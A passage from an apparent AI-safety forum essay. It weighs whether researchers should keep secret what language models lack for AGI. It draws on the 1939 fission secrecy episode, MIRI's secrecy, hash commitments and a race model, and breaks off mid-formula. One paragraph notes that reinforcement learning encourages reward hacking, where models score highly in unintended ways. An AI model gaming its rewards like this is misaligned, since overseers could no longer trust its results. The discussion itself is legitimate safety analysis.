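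To find out whether she was alone in her optimism, Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include the main schools of thought, from academics and company staff to people at MIRI. She gave them a page on the risks and benefits and a longer description of the projects she might fund. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, none chose plain "negative", and four had no idea.

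People were less enthusiastic at first. Only 16 were instinctively in favour, and 11 felt torn. Soares, who had signed MIRI's secrecy policy, was one of the four who had no idea. He feared that the tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. Another respondent leaned in favour but thought it would be bad if the money paid for a $5 million training run on game environments.

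A commenter objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the respondents herself and began her email with "I want to launch". The survey wasn't anonymous, so anyone who opposed the plan had to tell her so, and some of them might later have wanted a grant from her.

The low response rate matters less than it seems to, because even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favour. But that calculation assumes the 25 meant what they said, and the commenter's objection is a reason to doubt that. Christiano had written shortly before that small groups shouldn't act against the consensus about risk, and that he believed most safety researchers supported sharing information about capabilities. The survey result matches that belief but isn't fully independent support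 for it, because he and Cotra are married. She disclosed this and ruled out any grant to the evaluation team at his organisation.

The vote was about measuring existing models, so it doesn't show what the same people would think about publishing a mechanism that the models lack. A survey could extend the method to whether researchers should publish named gaps, proposed mechanisms or working designs, and it wouldn't need to reveal any particular one. An independent organiser and secret ballots would make the answers easier to trust.

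### People outside the agreement

Even a perfect vote binds only the people who accept the result. If one of our twenty researchers doesn't agree to abide by it, there is still a 16% chance that the harmful disclosure comes out. If five don't, the chance is back to 58%.

Those figures are optimistic, because they assume that the holdouts want the same thing as everyone else. A person who thinks earlier AGI would be good is judging a disclosure by different standards from the group's, not misjudging it by the same ones. LeCun and Sutton published their diagnoses for that sort of reason, and thinking more carefully about the curse would give them no reason to stop. Other people may not know there is anything to agree about. The players and researchers who separately discovered chain of thought in 2020 could not have joined a pact to conceal it before they knew about it. Silence among those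 who fear AGI can then delay disclosure only until somebody else publishes.

### The fission pact that failed

Physicists faced this problem in 1939, soon after they learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If the split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the physicists' response from letters, telegrams and interviews.

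Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions for more than five years. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that it might be necessary to stop publication, and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on a plan. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

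By then, Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia had independently found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but at a meeting with Szilard and Edward Teller he accepted the majority's decision and asked *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. This was the kind of vote that Bostrom and his co-authors would later recommend, and everyone at the meeting abided by it. Then the physicists heard that Joliot had published, and Fermi saw no point in holding the papers back any longer.

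Szilard and his friends tried to organise a wider pact anyway. They proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts.

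Joliot's team called the proposal reasonable but too late. They believed in open science, and they feared that rivals would get the credit, leaving the team struggling to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan. They had probably also seen a news story that wrongly credited Americans with making their discovery first.

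On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart thinks the pact had come "within an inch of success".

It may have been further away than that. According to Weart, the French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. But Bostrom and colleagues mention another discoverer, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed the extra neutrons in 1939 and at first told nobody. People who are already keeping a secret are easy to leave out of the count, so a group considering a pact will tend to underestimate how many others it would need.

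### The silence that held

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out that September, but those in the United States carried on. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper concluding that a reactor would probably work, and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to conceal a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and kept it secret only after George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group, asked him to. In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, asked Szilard about a paper in which Turner had unknowingly predicted the easiest route to a bomb. A reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner agreed to delay the paper.

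Two weeks later, *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley describing the first step of the same process. They hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Protests from their colleagues, some as far away as Britain, helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for a better system. Breit asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee released the harmless papers and passed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

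Breit had several advantages. German troops were overrunning France, and even physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier now felt they were practically at war. Nearly every important American physics paper went through *Physical Review*, so he had few editors to persuade. Authors didn't have to give up credit, because Breit planned to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and a note about their public spirit. They could still get criticism from the colleagues best able to give it.

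Secrecy on this scale was itself a clue. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals and concluded that the West was working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin to say so, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, and the Nuclear Museum also dates the letter to 1942. Soviet intelligence confirmed his guess. One researcher who stopped posting about language models would hardly attract this kind of attention, but a whole field that went quiet might.

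The silence also did not bind people who had never agreed to it. In late 1945 nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania used the official report on the bomb project to work out what they could of the rest. They prepared their notes for publication early the next year, according to Physics Today (2012). In the 1970s the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and printed it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

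### Did hiding the carbon result matter?

Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, is a convenient one. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it.

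*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this story. The modern figure for carbon's neutron absorption is about 3.2 millibarns. Fermi got 3.0 in April 1940, probably through a lucky error, since a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. In Germany, Walther Bothe got 7.5 in January 1941. His graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, than any that Fermi tested. A colleague detected the boron within months, and a German army review in February 1942 acknowledged it but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

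Pure graphite requires pure coke, which manufacturers make from petroleum or coal. The Americans succeeded after finding an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany's best graphite producer had lost its American supply in January 1940, three months before Fermi made his measurement, and German steelmakers were desperate for the coke that was available.

If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's number that something was wrong with their graphite, but they would not have gained a better material. Learning this a year earlier might still have helped them a little, because their army was more interested then. The secrecy also misled British physicists, who were allies and continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice. So the most famous success of scientific secrecy may have achieved much less than people thought, and we know this only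 because historians can now read both sides' papers.

### What a pact about AI would lack

Language model researchers can put their ideas online without asking an editor, so a journal could not hold back their work as *Physical Review* held back fission papers at Breit's urging. Organizers could still copy Breit's promise of delayed credit, for instance by having a trusted body store dated descriptions of withheld ideas. That might persuade people who publish mainly for recognition, but not those who want AGI sooner.

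Breit's physicists also had a different aim from Byrnes. They wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, and their papers still circulated among the Americans who could help build it. Byrnes doesn't want anybody to build AGI sooner, so he would have to keep his ideas from the people who could do most with them. Rotblat's silence in 1939 was more like the silence Byrnes would need. Rotblat thought the chain reaction was a threat to mankind and vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he took the idea to his colleagues in Britain.

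## The cost of reasons that cannot be checked

Byrnes says publicly that language models won't reach AGI but keeps many of his reasons to himself, so his readers have to decide what to do with his conclusion without being able to check those reasons. Breit's physicists kept their fission papers from Germany, but they still read one another's work, so they had a fair chance of catching mistakes.

### Asking what to study

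One reader described the difficulty in a comment on Byrnes's 2024 reply to Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on both AI and the brain. Byrnes and George both expect AGI to come from something like the learning algorithm of the cortex. George is trying to work out that algorithm, while Byrnes wants people to learn how to give such an AI safe motives first. George has compared the companies behind language models to airship makers, and people like himself to the Wright brothers. Because George already thought language models were the wrong kind of algorithm, Byrnes took that for granted and argued only about safety.

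Suppose developers train a language model with 10²⁹ calculations, several thousand times what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, and let it keep retraining itself on the tasks it encounters. The resulting system might be clunky and wasteful but still just good enough to invent a better design within a year or two. The reader thought nobody could be confident either way before someone ran the experiment.

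Byrnes answered that his post was about a future in which AGI doesn't involve language models and human researchers invent it. He said that anyone who thought this future extremely unlikely could agree to disagree, and that he probably wouldn't debate how likely it was, partly because he regards his reasons as an information hazard.

The reader replied that language models might well fall short of AGI, but they doubted that anyone could know this today. Knowing it would require "a thing I could study that should change my mind", and if there was such a thing, they wanted to know what it was.

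The request is modest, since the reader asked Byrnes only where to look, not for proof. But an argument strong enough to convince an informed reader that language models will fail has to explain what they lack, and Byrnes wants to keep that diagnosis private. He can't point to such an argument without revealing some of the diagnosis. If he says nothing, the reader can't tell whether he has a decisive argument or only a strong hunch.

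Byrnes was candid about how sure he was, but that gave readers nothing to study. He wrote that he doesn't share the "supremely high confidence and swagger" of LeCun, Chollet, Marcus or George, and would more likely say that he expects language models to level off but "who knows".

### Believe it or ignore it

Readers who are told only that an argument exists cannot test its weakest step, or accept it for one kind of model and reject it for another. They have to decide how far to trust the person who claims to have it, and that claim is weak evidence that the argument is good, because people with bad arguments also think they have good ones.

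Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of private arguments of this kind are sound. If 80% of people with a sound argument would say they had good reasons, and 60% of people with an unsound one would say the same, then hearing someone say it raises the chance that their argument is sound from 30% to only 36%. If competent critics who read the arguments would approve 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, a critic's approval would raise the chance from 30% to 77%.

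Private reasons from different people are also hard to combine. At least two people who commented on Byrnes's 2023 post said they were withholding something too. If Byrnes and two of these commenters had separate arguments that each doubled the odds that language models are a dead end, together the arguments would multiply those odds by eight, but if all three people had thought of the same argument, the odds would only double. Outsiders can't tell which is the case, and the three may not know either.

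Silence also skews the public debate. In a 2019 discussion, one commenter imagined that Alice worries about biological weapons and someone publishes an essay claiming such weapons are too hard to make. Alice can't answer with instructions for making one, so readers see a confident argument and no rebuttal. Likewise, people who think scaling will work can point to every new result, while a sceptic who fears helping developers has to leave out the best reply. Readers who know this should allow for arguments they aren't hearing, but they can't judge how good those arguments are.

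Many AI researchers choose to ignore such critics. In 2018 LeCun told Marcus that he and others had long been saying the same things about the limits of deep learning, but that "we are actually trying to do something about it". People often judge critics by whether they are trying to fix the flaws they see. This is a poor test of whether an argument is right, but a critic who won't even name the flaw is bound to fail it.

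### When the evidence changes

Ruthenis published his predictions in *A Bear Case*, so readers can check them against what happens. Byrnes has kept his theory private, which means only he can check it, and he has to remember what it implied before the results came in. Anyone doing this alone can easily adjust a theory after each surprise, find each adjustment reasonable, and end up with a theory that no longer rules out much.

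We can't tell whether this happened to Byrnes. In the 2024 exchange he was largely noncommittal. A year later, in *Foom & Doom 1*, his verdict was "not soon, not ever". The models had improved a great deal in between. He may have found a better argument, or he may only have written more forcefully, since he told a reader of the later post that he was "not that confident". Without his reasons, nobody else can work out whether the results in between should have made him more or less sure.

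Researchers have even fewer chances to correct their decisions about secrecy than their theories. In a discussion of how safety researchers use the idea of information hazards, one commenter pointed out that a person can be very bad at judging what to keep secret for a very long time without noticing. If a researcher withholds an idea and no disaster follows, the outcome looks the same whether the decision was wise or the idea was harmless.

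### Secret reasons for expecting AGI soon

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, complained in 2019 about hidden reasons for believing AGI was near. She had told a colleague about an AI organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret because they might help people build it sooner. The colleague called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it.

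Taylor thought the people involved had incentives to believe that AGI was near, because the belief attracts money, but she didn't think most of them were consciously lying. One of her examples of these incentives was the Human Brain Project, which won a huge European grant after its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. She also reported that a respected person in AI safety had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments at all, in case thinking them through sped up AI.

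Several readers objected to her use of the word "scam" because the reasoning she described might be honest but biased. One thought she could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards expecting AGI late. Another said that most AI researchers already leaned that way, because they remembered earlier booms that had collapsed and didn't want to look like part of the hype. A third defended the secrecy by comparing it with early research on nuclear weapons. If you believe AGI is near because two particular technologies fit together, explaining why could lead other people to try combining them.

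Six years later, one participant said they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects, and that the people talking up AI in 2019 had been right about the direction. The participant could make that correction because they had argued in public. The organisation's conclusion has held up fairly well too, but we can't check its reasons, which may still have been bad.

Taylor returned to the subject in October 2021 in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She wrote that she had said little publicly about working as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, largely because she had been afraid. She recalled that managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since a colleague might then have to reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to go to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

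Her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), argued that MIRI's secrecy withheld information people needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary. This is her most relevant point for Byrnes's readers. She also recalled an exchange which implied that MIRI already knew of a workable design for AGI. Without access to the work, even an employee had to guess how seriously to take such a hint.

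A reply from her former employer's side accepted that she was truthfully reporting her memories. Other readers argued about the rule itself. One thought it "seems nuts" to stop people who understand the danger from talking to each other. Another replied that military and intelligence organisations routinely restrict secrets to those who need them, because even trustworthy people sometimes make mistakes. A third pointed out that by the time researchers know they have a dangerous secret, it may be too late to make rules. The most practical suggestion was to let researchers say that they were working on something secret without saying what.

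Some people hid the belief as well as the reasons. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion of the large AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, a commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to the organisation. The speakers wanted to take seriously the possibility that AGI was near. They demanded confidentiality because they feared other people would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of a confidential event, so readers can't check it either.

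Taylor was objecting to hidden reasons for thinking AGI was close. Byrnes's hidden reasons are for thinking the most popular route to it won't work, but an outsider can't check them either.

### Paying for work nobody can inspect

Donors and employers have to act on claims like these, often before anyone can test them. After MIRI decided in 2018 to stop publishing most of its results, its donors could no longer read much of what they were paying for. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other groups. An employee, speaking only for themselves, replied that they thought the institute's published work on the theory of agents had been a clear success, while the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing.

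Both halves of that judgement could be true, since a good bet can lose. But to judge whether it was a good bet, a donor has to see what the researchers knew when they made it. The donor can read papers on the theory of agents, but for secret research mostly has to rely on what people who worked on it say.

One commenter on MIRI's secrecy argued that if funders refuse to pay for secret work, people with dangerous ideas will have to publish them to earn a living, but if funders do pay, anyone can claim a dangerous insight and collect the money. The commenter proposed giving "tenure" to people who have already done impressive public work, and called them "sorcerers". Funders would pay them to keep working, but nobody would have to believe their secret conclusions or take instructions based on them.

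A reply accepted the idea of tenure but warned against planning around anyone's supposed secret. Many people in AI say they have important secret ideas, and many of them have respectable achievements, but very few such ideas have ever amounted to much. Without further evidence, an outsider should therefore put the chance that any one person's secrets would produce AGI at close to zero. Byrnes would easily qualify for tenure on his published neuroscience. That work shows he thinks carefully about the brain, which is some reason to take his view of language models seriously, but a much weaker reason than the argument itself would be.

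Graduate students face the same problem when they choose what to work on. One who trusts Byrnes might spend years preparing for brain-like AGI, while one who doesn't might spend them on language models. Both would be basing that decision partly on how trustworthy Byrnes seems.

### A field that shares less than its rival

One alignment researcher has argued that strict secrecy weakens safety research compared with research that makes AI more capable. Capabilities researchers have mostly shared their work freely and built on each other's. They also get quicker feedback from experiments and, generally, better mentoring. Safety researchers are fewer, and secrecy stops newcomers from learning what the field already knows. The researcher argued that Einstein, an unknown patent clerk, couldn't have made his first great discoveries if the leading professors had shared the physics of the day only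 in private.

Dividing people into closed groups removes most of their chances to help each other. An open field of 200 researchers has 19,900 pairs who could exchange ideas. If the same people work in twenty closed groups of ten, only 900 pairs can. Most of the lost pairs would have had nothing useful to say to each other, but nobody knows in advance which pairs are the exceptions.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* proposes, as a compromise, one central organisation where the best researchers work, "open on the inside, closed to the outside". It says MIRI could have been that organisation but had not lived up to its potential. Taylor's account suggests that one reason was a rule against asking colleagues about their work, which made the organisation closed on the inside too.

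Another objector thought the critic undervalued big ideas. In this view, a few people supply a field's central insight and many others work out its consequences, so a small closed group might do the most important part. The favourite example is Claude Shannon, who worked out the mathematics of communication at Bell Labs in the 1940s, and much of his work surprised other engineers. Others in the discussion doubted that he was so far ahead, since Ralph Hartley had published on the subject in 1928. But even if Shannon needed little help to find his theory, engineers had to read it before they could use it. Secrecy seems most likely to hurt safety researchers when they think they have solved a problem, because they then need other people to try to break the solution.

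### Acting without persuading anyone

Keeping an argument private doesn't make it weaker. If Byrnes has good reasons to expect brain-like AGI, he should prepare for it whether or not his readers agree, just as an investor can buy shares based on a sound analysis they haven't published.

He asks less of other people than it may seem. In the exchange under the George reply, he said that many alignment researchers who don't share his view still see more than a 10% chance of people inventing AGI without language models. Nobody needs to know his secret reasons to arrive at 10%. He thinks that chance is enough to make such a future worth planning for, and he is surely right.

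He is also reluctant to draw people away from preparing for dangerous language models, because too few are doing it. And if people are trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible, he doesn't want to persuade them that they are working on the wrong thing. These reasons for not arguing are unrelated to hiding a mechanism.

The defence is stronger for his own choice of research than for his advice to other people. He told George that he was unenthusiastic about government regulation of large training runs, and in 2023 he had argued that a pause would probably backfire if AGI has to come from something other than language models. A legislator who thinks that condition is 10% likely to be true should judge a pause very differently from one who thinks it is 90% likely. The public evidence doesn't justify 90%, and the arguments that might justify it are private.

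### Ways to check part of a secret

People can let others test part of a belief without revealing their reasons for it. The easiest way is to say how much of their reasoning is private. One reply to Taylor suggested that people publish their probabilities of AGI by various dates, along with what share of their reasoning they are withholding and what share rests on public considerations, such as how long past inventions took. Readers could then discount the private share as they saw fit. An objector worried that if someone gives only three of their five reasons, readers will mistake those three for the full case.

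Readers can learn more from dated predictions. Suppose Byrnes named five tasks and gave each a 90% chance that no language model would manage it before 2029, while a doubtful reader put the chance at 50%. If the tasks are independent and the models fail at all five, the odds in favour of his view over the reader's rise by a factor of about 19. Each task that a model managed would instead divide those odds by five. A good record would show that he can predict what language models will fail at, but not why they fail or whether they will keep failing after 2029.

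The most informative predictions may also reveal part of the secret. A commenter in the 2019 discussion said that the American government justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, and that the Soviets could see it wouldn't, assumed it had a hidden purpose, and built their own. There was no hidden purpose, but if there had been, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. A developer could likewise study a list of oddly specific predicted failures and ask what the researcher who wrote it knew.

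Someone who doesn't want to reveal even that much can seal a text with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. A common version, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a text's hash quickly, but no one knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its hash, or to find two different texts with the same hash.

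A researcher would write down what they think language models lack, add a long run of random characters, and post the hash of the whole document. The random characters would prevent readers from hashing guesses such as "long-term memory" until one matched. Years later the researcher could publish the document, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the text had not changed. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he announced his law of springs as a Latin anagram and gave the solution two years later.

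Publishing a hash of the document would stop a researcher from quietly changing the theory as new results came in. It would also give the researcher credit if somebody else published the idea first, and by then opening the document would probably do little harm. But a hash doesn't show that the theory is right or even coherent, and nobody can criticise a document they can't read. A dishonest person could also hash twenty contradictory theories and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, the researcher would have to announce the number of documents beforehand and promise to open them all by a certain date. If a theory was correct and nobody else had found it by then, keeping the promise might be dangerous.

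Bets show whether people believe what they say. Someone who risks $4 to win $1 on language models failing at a task by 2029 presumably thinks the chance of failure is above 80%. But a bet that language models will never reach AGI has no settlement date, so people have to bet on something narrower. Someone who expects language models to become AGI and kill everyone also has little reason to bet on it, since they would be dead before they could spend the winnings. And people can sincerely bet on a bad theory, so their willingness to bet doesn't show that the theory is right.

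Of these methods, only private review lets someone else find a mistake before events reveal it. It works best if the reader is inclined to disagree. Byrnes would learn more, and prove more, by showing his argument to a competent researcher who expects scaling to succeed than to one who already studies the cortex. A commenter in the 2019 discussion suggested finding a person whom both sides trust. One proposal would go further by having several safety laboratories share their private research with independent researchers who sign confidentiality agreements. Its author admitted that academics, who need to publish, might not join, and that every new member could leak. A small panel could also miss whatever its members tend to overlook, or receive more secret research than it could read.

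A reviewer couldn't settle whether language models are a dead end, but could answer part of the question Byrnes left open under the George reply. They could tell the reader whether something exists today that could convince an open-minded person who studied it, even if they couldn't say what it is.

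## When withholding a diagnosis lowers risk

A researcher who thinks they know what language models lack can roughly estimate how much time they would buy by keeping quiet:

time bought = R × L × A × M

R is the chance that the diagnosis is right, and L is the chance that developers lack it if it is right. If both are true, A is the chance that developers would notice the disclosure and act on it, and M is the number of months it would save them. The table shows two worked examples with invented numbers.

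| Disclosure | R | L | A | M | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare label, such as "long-term memory" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 24 | About one day |
| A working design | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 24 | About three months |

Withholding the design gains 80 times as much time as withholding the label, because developers are ten times as likely to act on a design they can run and eight times as likely not to have it already. This estimate assumes that the label and the design each save developers 24 months. The gap should be wider, because developers who hear only the label still have to invent the memory. If the label saved them three months, withholding it would gain about three hours.

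M varies most from one diagnosis to another because it depends on how soon somebody else would have the same idea. It was about 20 days in the example of three people discovering chain of thought within two months, and it would be ten years for an insight that one person has per decade. R can't exceed 1, but it can be far below 0.3, and it probably should be for most people who believe they have found the missing ingredient. If R is 0.01, keeping quiet about the working design gains three days.

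Some people would object to considering whether others will make the same discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against misuse. They accept that publication does less harm if attackers would have found the knowledge anyway. But they don't think researchers should excuse publishing something because another group will soon publish it. In their view, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

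Suppose five safety researchers will find the same mechanism a year apart, and somebody who welcomes AGI will publish it a year after the fifth finds it. The first researcher expects the second to publish, decides that a year's delay isn't worth much, and publishes. The others would have reasoned the same way, but if all five had kept quiet, they would have delayed publication by five years, until the sixth person published regardless. It seems best for researchers to treat people who reason as they do as deciding along with them, and to treat everyone else's publications as outside their control. M is therefore short for anything LeCun or Sutton is close to finding.

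### What speaking is worth

A disclosure can also improve forecasts, direct safety research at the right problem and inform policy. To compare these benefits with the lost time, suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety. They lose about three person-years of work if AGI arrives a day sooner, and about 240 if it arrives three months sooner.

The label has to make up for three lost years. If it has a 30% chance of being right, it would need to move ten people from the wrong problem to the right one for a year when it is right. That seems achievable. The working design would have to do the same for 800 people. Even that is conceivable if nearly everyone is trying to make the wrong kind of AI safe, but those 800 people could learn what they needed without developers getting the code. Both figures leave out the harm of sending people after a wrong diagnosis and the value people place on extra months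 of life if they expect AGI to kill them.

Policymakers may not need the technical details. A legislator who plans to control AGI by monitoring large data centres would want to know that some researchers expect it to need very little computing power. Those researchers could say so without explaining how it would work.

A warning also does more good if someone can act on it. When a researcher reports a flaw in a program, the maker can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The remedy was to replace the whole lock system, which few owners would want to pay for. Publishing a mechanism for AGI would be more like the master key case, because nobody has a fix ready. Shevlane and Dafoe mainly analyze deliberate misuse, though they suggest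 their analysis also applies to careless use, which is closer to what Byrnes fears.

Silence also makes the time it gains less useful, because extra months help only if people use them to prepare, and people find it hard to prepare for a system that nobody has described to them. Byrnes recognises a version of this problem in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the final steps to superintelligence to go much faster if word gets out about how the next kind of AI works, but keeping it secret would prevent public evaluation of the risk and widespread research on how to make the AI safe.

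### Christiano's guesses

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better language-model agents would slow it by half a day later, because developers would use up easy improvements that they would otherwise have made when more money arrived. He was sympathetic to estimates of this offsetting slowdown ranging from 0 to 0.9 days.

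He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much to technical safety researchers once AI was very powerful, since they could study dangerous behaviour directly. On these estimates, an extra half day then would make up for the day lost to acceleration. He remained ambivalent about the acceleration, though, and strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

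He also made "a wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about what models can and can't do were 5–10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He thought developers and governments that underestimate AI would take too few precautions, and that people outside the field would learn more from published results than the people advancing AI fastest, who already knew the models well.

A bare label is fairly close to what he had in mind, because he explicitly included discussion of existing models' limits and weaknesses. If his ratio holds for the label in our example, publishing it loses a day and does as much good as five to ten extra days would. His figures don't apply to a mechanism for a successor paradigm. He thought progress in language models came mainly from scale and didn't depend much on detailed knowledge of their weaknesses, whereas a new paradigm may need only one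 more idea. He also favoured agents because they work through steps that people can read, and nobody knows whether a successor would do the same.

Even for language models, his guesses are becoming outdated. He thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways nobody intended. Developers have since made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which encourages reward hacking.

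One part of his reasoning might favour publishing an idea for a new paradigm. He expected early progress to slow later progress more in areas with little investment, because those areas can expand easily later. He argued that the world would have been safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 on the computers of the time, since further progress would then have been slower and easier to regulate. A new paradigm might also be safer if people found it before the world built many more chips. But this works only if the new paradigm needs a lot of computing power or long further development. Byrnes thinks it needs neither, and expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs when the first one arrives. If Byrnes is right, bringing the discovery forward by a day brings superintelligence forward by about a day, with little or no later slowdown to offset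 it.

### If AGI needs only one graphics card

Silence would help most if Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level AGI. He also thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, turning it into superintelligence will take only "maybe 0–30 person-years" of further work. The *AI 2027* scenario puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the step to take two years at most and doesn't rule out it happening within a single training run. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it was known.

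With that many groups, somebody would probably act on a disclosure. If 20,000 of them could use the method and each had a one in 10,000 chance of seriously trying it, there is an 86% chance that at least one would. If nobody else would have had the idea for ten years, and the other numbers are the same as for the working design, silence delays AGI by about two years, which is a very large benefit. The delay falls to seven weeks if the diagnosis has a 2% chance of being right instead of 30%.

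Byrnes's figures for computing power are roughly consistent with one another. He says training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², which would take a fast gaming card about six years at roughly 10¹⁴ calculations a second. But he expects researchers to use something more like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips. At full speed, each does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so ten would finish in about 23 days, which a university group could manage. The arithmetic doesn't show that a brain-like algorithm would work with so little computing power.

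His estimate of 0–30 person-years depends on intelligence having a simple core. One reader replied that a simple idea can still take years to get right. The reader said that much of what makes modern language models work would fit into a 30-page guide, but researchers needed many years to work it out. The reader expected people to build weak, inefficient versions of the new paradigm first, run them on huge clusters and probably combine them with language models. On this view, somebody would use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

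The reader also drew on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Byrnes had argued that such a program needs a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but very little more to go far beyond it. The reader estimated that going far beyond that level takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power as reaching it.

Byrnes already argues in his post that a gradual transition requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be. He thinks that once people understand in outline how the brain works things out, they can take the details from 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. The reader thought this was possible but unlikely. An inefficient version seems more likely to come first, as usually happens with new technology, though it might appear only shortly before the efficient one.

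The history of language models gives the reader some support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as computing power grows. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that the most important advances tended to depend on computing power in this way. In its experiments, such advances either did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse.

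If the missing ingredient behaves like that, someone who tests it on one graphics card may conclude that it is useless. But both papers are about language models. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argued that the long series of improvements to language models reflects their reliance on data and computing power, a reliance that brain-like AGI wouldn't share. The papers make his scenario less likely, but they can't rule out a different kind of algorithm.

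### Expensive and cheap ingredients

Only a few companies can use an ingredient that needs huge computing power. If five companies each have a 5% chance of acting on a disclosure, the chance that at least one does is 23%. Those companies also employ many of the people most likely to find the ingredient anyway, so telling them saves them less time. Governments can also watch their data centres.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Hardly anyone is in that zone if the missing ingredient is very expensive to use, but if it is cheap, the zone could include university groups, start-ups and hobbyists. It included academics when they reproduced parts of reasoning models for less than $500.

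Needing few resources can also make an ingredient easier to discover, as it did with chain of thought. Silence is therefore most valuable when an ingredient takes few resources to use but is hard to find. Byrnes believes he is in roughly this position. Someone who has noticed a weakness while using a commercial chatbot is not, since millions of other people use the same chatbot and could notice it too.

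### Openness in a race

Developers compete, and what they know about their rivals affects how careful they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance is k = x − s, because safety work slows it down. The winner's technology works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. The first state wins with probability

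P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

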